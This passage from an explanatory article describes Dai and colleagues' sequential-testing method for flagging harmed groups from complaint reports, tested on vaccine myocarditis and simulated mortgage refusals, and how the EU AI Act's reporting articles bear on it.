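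These numbers are impressively small, and the studies that confirmed young men as the worst-affected group came later. But Dai and colleagues knew which side effect to look for. They suggest, plausibly, that the case studies doctors published in early 2021 could have prompted someone to run the test at the time. Without that hint, an administrator might have had to monitor 1,000 symptoms in each of the 29 groups. The correction would then roughly double the evidence needed for each flag, which is still manageable.

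A more serious weakness is that young men already get myocarditis more often than other people, so they would be over-represented in the reports even if the vaccine were harmless. Vaccine regulators usually avoid this problem by comparing the reports from each group with the number of cases they would expect without the vaccine, which for myocarditis is at most about two per million doses. This comparison can show whether the vaccine is adding cases, whereas comparing a group's share of reports with its share of vaccinated people only shows which group has the most cases for its size.

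Dai and colleagues chose a *β* of 2 because they assumed that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate for all reports. Under that assumption, a flag strictly shows only that some of the group's reports are genuine. The relative-risk formula is more useful because it shows that if young men over-reported by at most 50%, the flag at a *β* of 3 means their risk was at least twice the average.

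### Refused mortgages

The second experiment used American mortgage applications from 2019. In 2021, journalists at the US news organisation The Markup had found that racial gaps in loan approvals remained after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues tested whether complaints from refused applicants could have revealed these gaps. They used the journalists' data on conventional loans from three of the largest lenders, covering about 183,000 applicants, and defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted applicants as harmed if they were refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

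No complaints database exists for these refusals, so Dai and colleagues simulated three versions of one. In the first, the reporting rate fell from 90% among refused applicants with healthy finances to 10% among those with the worst. In the second, every refused applicant reported. In the third, which the researchers consider unlikely, the rate rose from 10% among those with the healthiest finances to 90% among those with the weakest.

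The table gives the number of reports the betting test needed to flag its first group, averaged over 100 random orderings. The figure in brackets is that group's true relative risk.

| *β* | Healthier applicants report more | All report | Healthier applicants report less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
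| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

On average, the first group flagged actually suffered the harm at least 65% more often than the average applicant, even when most of the reports came from people with poor finances. The paper doesn't name the groups. Raising *β* from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed more than tenfold, and in one ordering the test still hadn't flagged any group after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small *β* and raising it as reports come in. This doesn't add false alarms, because repeating a sequential test with a different *β* is like reading another value from the same confidence interval.

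The approximate count was much faster than the strict count but less reliable. At a *β* of 1.2, it needed an average of 60 to 85 reports to flag a group. At one setting, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05, though neighbouring settings gave 1.47 and 1.58. At a *β* of 1.8, with healthier applicants reporting more, the strict count never flagged a group within 40,000 reports.

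Real complaints would arrive more slowly than the simulated ones. If one in 100 refused applicants reported, collecting 519 reports would take about 52,000 refusals. The simulation also made reporting depend only on an applicant's finances, so financially healthy applicants were equally likely to report regardless of racial group. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when one group is less willing to complain.

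Even so, reports per harm varied widely between groups. When everyone reported, the most over-reporting group filed 2.3 times as many reports per harm as the average, because more of its refused applicants had weak finances, and reports from those applicants didn't involve the harm in question. With a *b* of 2.3, a flag at a *β* of 1.8 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.78, which isn't evidence of unequal harm. The method did far better than its guarantee on this data, but an administrator couldn't have known beforehand that it would.

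### Groups that seldom report

The formula for relative risk requires only an upper limit on over-reporting. If that limit is right, a flag is good evidence of harm. But a group that seldom reports can suffer a great deal without being flagged, so the lack of a flag is little evidence that a group is unharmed.

Suppose 10,000 of a system's 100,000 users belong to one group. The system harms 3% of the group and 1% of everyone else, which makes the group's relative risk 2.5. Other users report 40% of the harms they suffer. The first three rows of the table show what the database receives if the group reports 40%, 20% or 10% of its harms. In the last row, the system harms 1% of all users, but the group reports 80% of its harms.

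| True relative risk | Harms the group reports | Group's reports | All reports | Share of reports ÷ share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 40% | 120 | 480 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 60 | 420 | 1.43 |
| 2.5 | 10% | 30 | 390 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 80% | 80 | 440 | 1.82 |

In the third row, the group looks safer than average even though its members suffer the harm three times as often as other users. No sequential test with a *β* above 1 should flag it, and more reports would only make the wrong answer look more certain. In the last row, a test with a *β* of 1.75 would eventually flag a group whose risk is average.

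An administrator who wants to reassure a group also needs a lower limit on how many reports it files per harm. If every group files at least half as many reports per harm as the average, a group whose share of the reports is below 1.2 times its share of the users has a relative risk below 2.4, which rules out only a very large disparity.

There is good evidence that reporting is unequal. In a 2024 study cited by Dai and colleagues, Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg examined the problems that residents report to city governments, such as fallen trees. They estimated reporting rates from how often several people reported the same problem, and found that the rates differed between neighbourhoods in New York and Chicago. That technique won't work for refused loans, because only one person can report each refusal.

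Some people can't report because they don't know anything has happened. Austin's bus drivers, for example, had reported none of the Waymo violations that the cameras recorded. Someone whose custody photograph wrongly appears in a police search may never hear about it, and a job applicant sees only a rejection. For harms like these, an operator's records are a much better source than complaints.

### Counting users and independent reports

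The method also assumes that the administrator knows each group's share of users, and an error in that share has the same effect as over-reporting. If the records show a group as 8% of users when it is really 10%, its apparent over-representation rises by a quarter. In the worked example, the guaranteed relative risk would fall from 1.4 to 1.12.

Dai and colleagues had to estimate some shares because the vaccination figures gave age and sex separately. They multiplied the share of people aged 12 to 17 by the share who were male. They also treated the shares as fixed, although the number of vaccinated teenagers must have jumped after 10 May. They say that the tests can handle changing shares if the administrator has current figures, but many operators would struggle to provide any figures at all. For example, about 60% of pymetrics's applicants had no recorded race.

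The baseline should also reflect exposure, so a lender's should count applications and not people.

Finally, the basic version of the method assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same source. Publicity breaks this assumption, because news about a suspected side effect leads people to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. A common cause also breaks it. For example, the 42 incidents during the San Francisco blackout are not separate pieces of evidence about the areas where they happened.

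The earlier betting example shows how much reports with a shared cause can raise the risk of a false alarm. Five reports in a row from the group turn $1 into $20.24, which is enough to flag the group if it is the only one being tested. If the group's true share of the reports is 17.5%, the first five independent reports will all come from it about once in 6,000 times. But if reports arrive in batches of five, each from friends with the same complaint, there is a 17.5% chance that the first batch will trigger a false alarm. Before testing, an administrator could merge reports that share a cause, but someone would have to judge which ones do.

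Dai and colleagues note that other sequential tests can relax the independence assumption. A different test can't correct for unequal reporting, because the reports don't show how many harms went unreported. The administrator would need outside data, such as a survey that asks a random sample of users whether the system harmed them and whether they reported it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, already calls for several kinds of report. Two of its duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI in products such as medical devices and AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring.

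Article 72 requires a company that provides a high-risk system to monitor it after sale. According to the European Commission's summary, the company must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance and compliance throughout its life.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must tell the national authority as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*). The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission published draft guidance and a report template for these incidents in September 2025 (European Commission's *Commission issues draft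 guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)).

Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its supervision (RGPD's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*). This right isn't limited to high-risk systems.

All three articles have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, kept that date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, Articles 72 and 73 will probably have little practical effect, because they apply only to high-risk systems. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness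 falls under the 2027 date, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Whether those reports would be enough

To use these reports, an administrator would need to know which groups each affected person belongs to and how many of the system's users belong to the same groups. Article 73 doesn't require providers to report either. A single refused loan would also rarely count as a serious incident. A lender that systematically refused one racial group would probably be breaching fundamental-rights law, but the provider might not realise this until somebody added up the refusals, which is what Dai and colleagues want the database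 to do.

Complaints under Article 85 are more like the reports in their proposal, because members of the public make them and they can concern small harms. The Commission's AI Office handles complaints about AI in very large online platforms and about many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities handle the rest. The AI Office's online form requires complainants to identify themselves, give contact details, name the country and describe the suspected breach, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. That list does not include age, sex or ethnicity. People who distrust the authorities may also be reluctant to give their names, which would make unequal reporting worse.

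Article 72 offers the best opportunity to find harmed groups from complaints, because a provider can collect complaints as part of its monitoring and can often find out who uses its system. The July amendments also make it easier to record ethnicity and other sensitive data, because a new Article 4a lets providers, and the organisations that use their systems, process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may not pass the data to anyone else, so a public database could not get complainants' ethnicity from the provider under this article. The provider would have to run the test itself and publish the result. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans, and could use them to recommend that providers record complaints by group.

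### After a group is flagged

Dai and colleagues' procedure ends by adding the flagged group to a list and taking any "requisite action". They leave open what a flag should mean in law. A flag shows that a group is over-represented among the reports, but a court would still want to know whether the system harmed the group unlawfully.

After a serious incident, the AI Act requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the incident report. A statistical flag doesn't trigger these duties by itself. A campaign group that found one could submit it as a complaint, which the authority would have to consider but could decide not to act on. The AI Office may also investigate after a complaint but doesn't have to.

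An operator that accepts the result still has to find the cause, repair it and check the repair, as Waymo's school-bus update showed. It may also decide that the repair has too many drawbacks. British police chiefs went back to the lower face-matching threshold even though they already had error rates for each group from a controlled test, which is much stronger evidence than a count of complaints.
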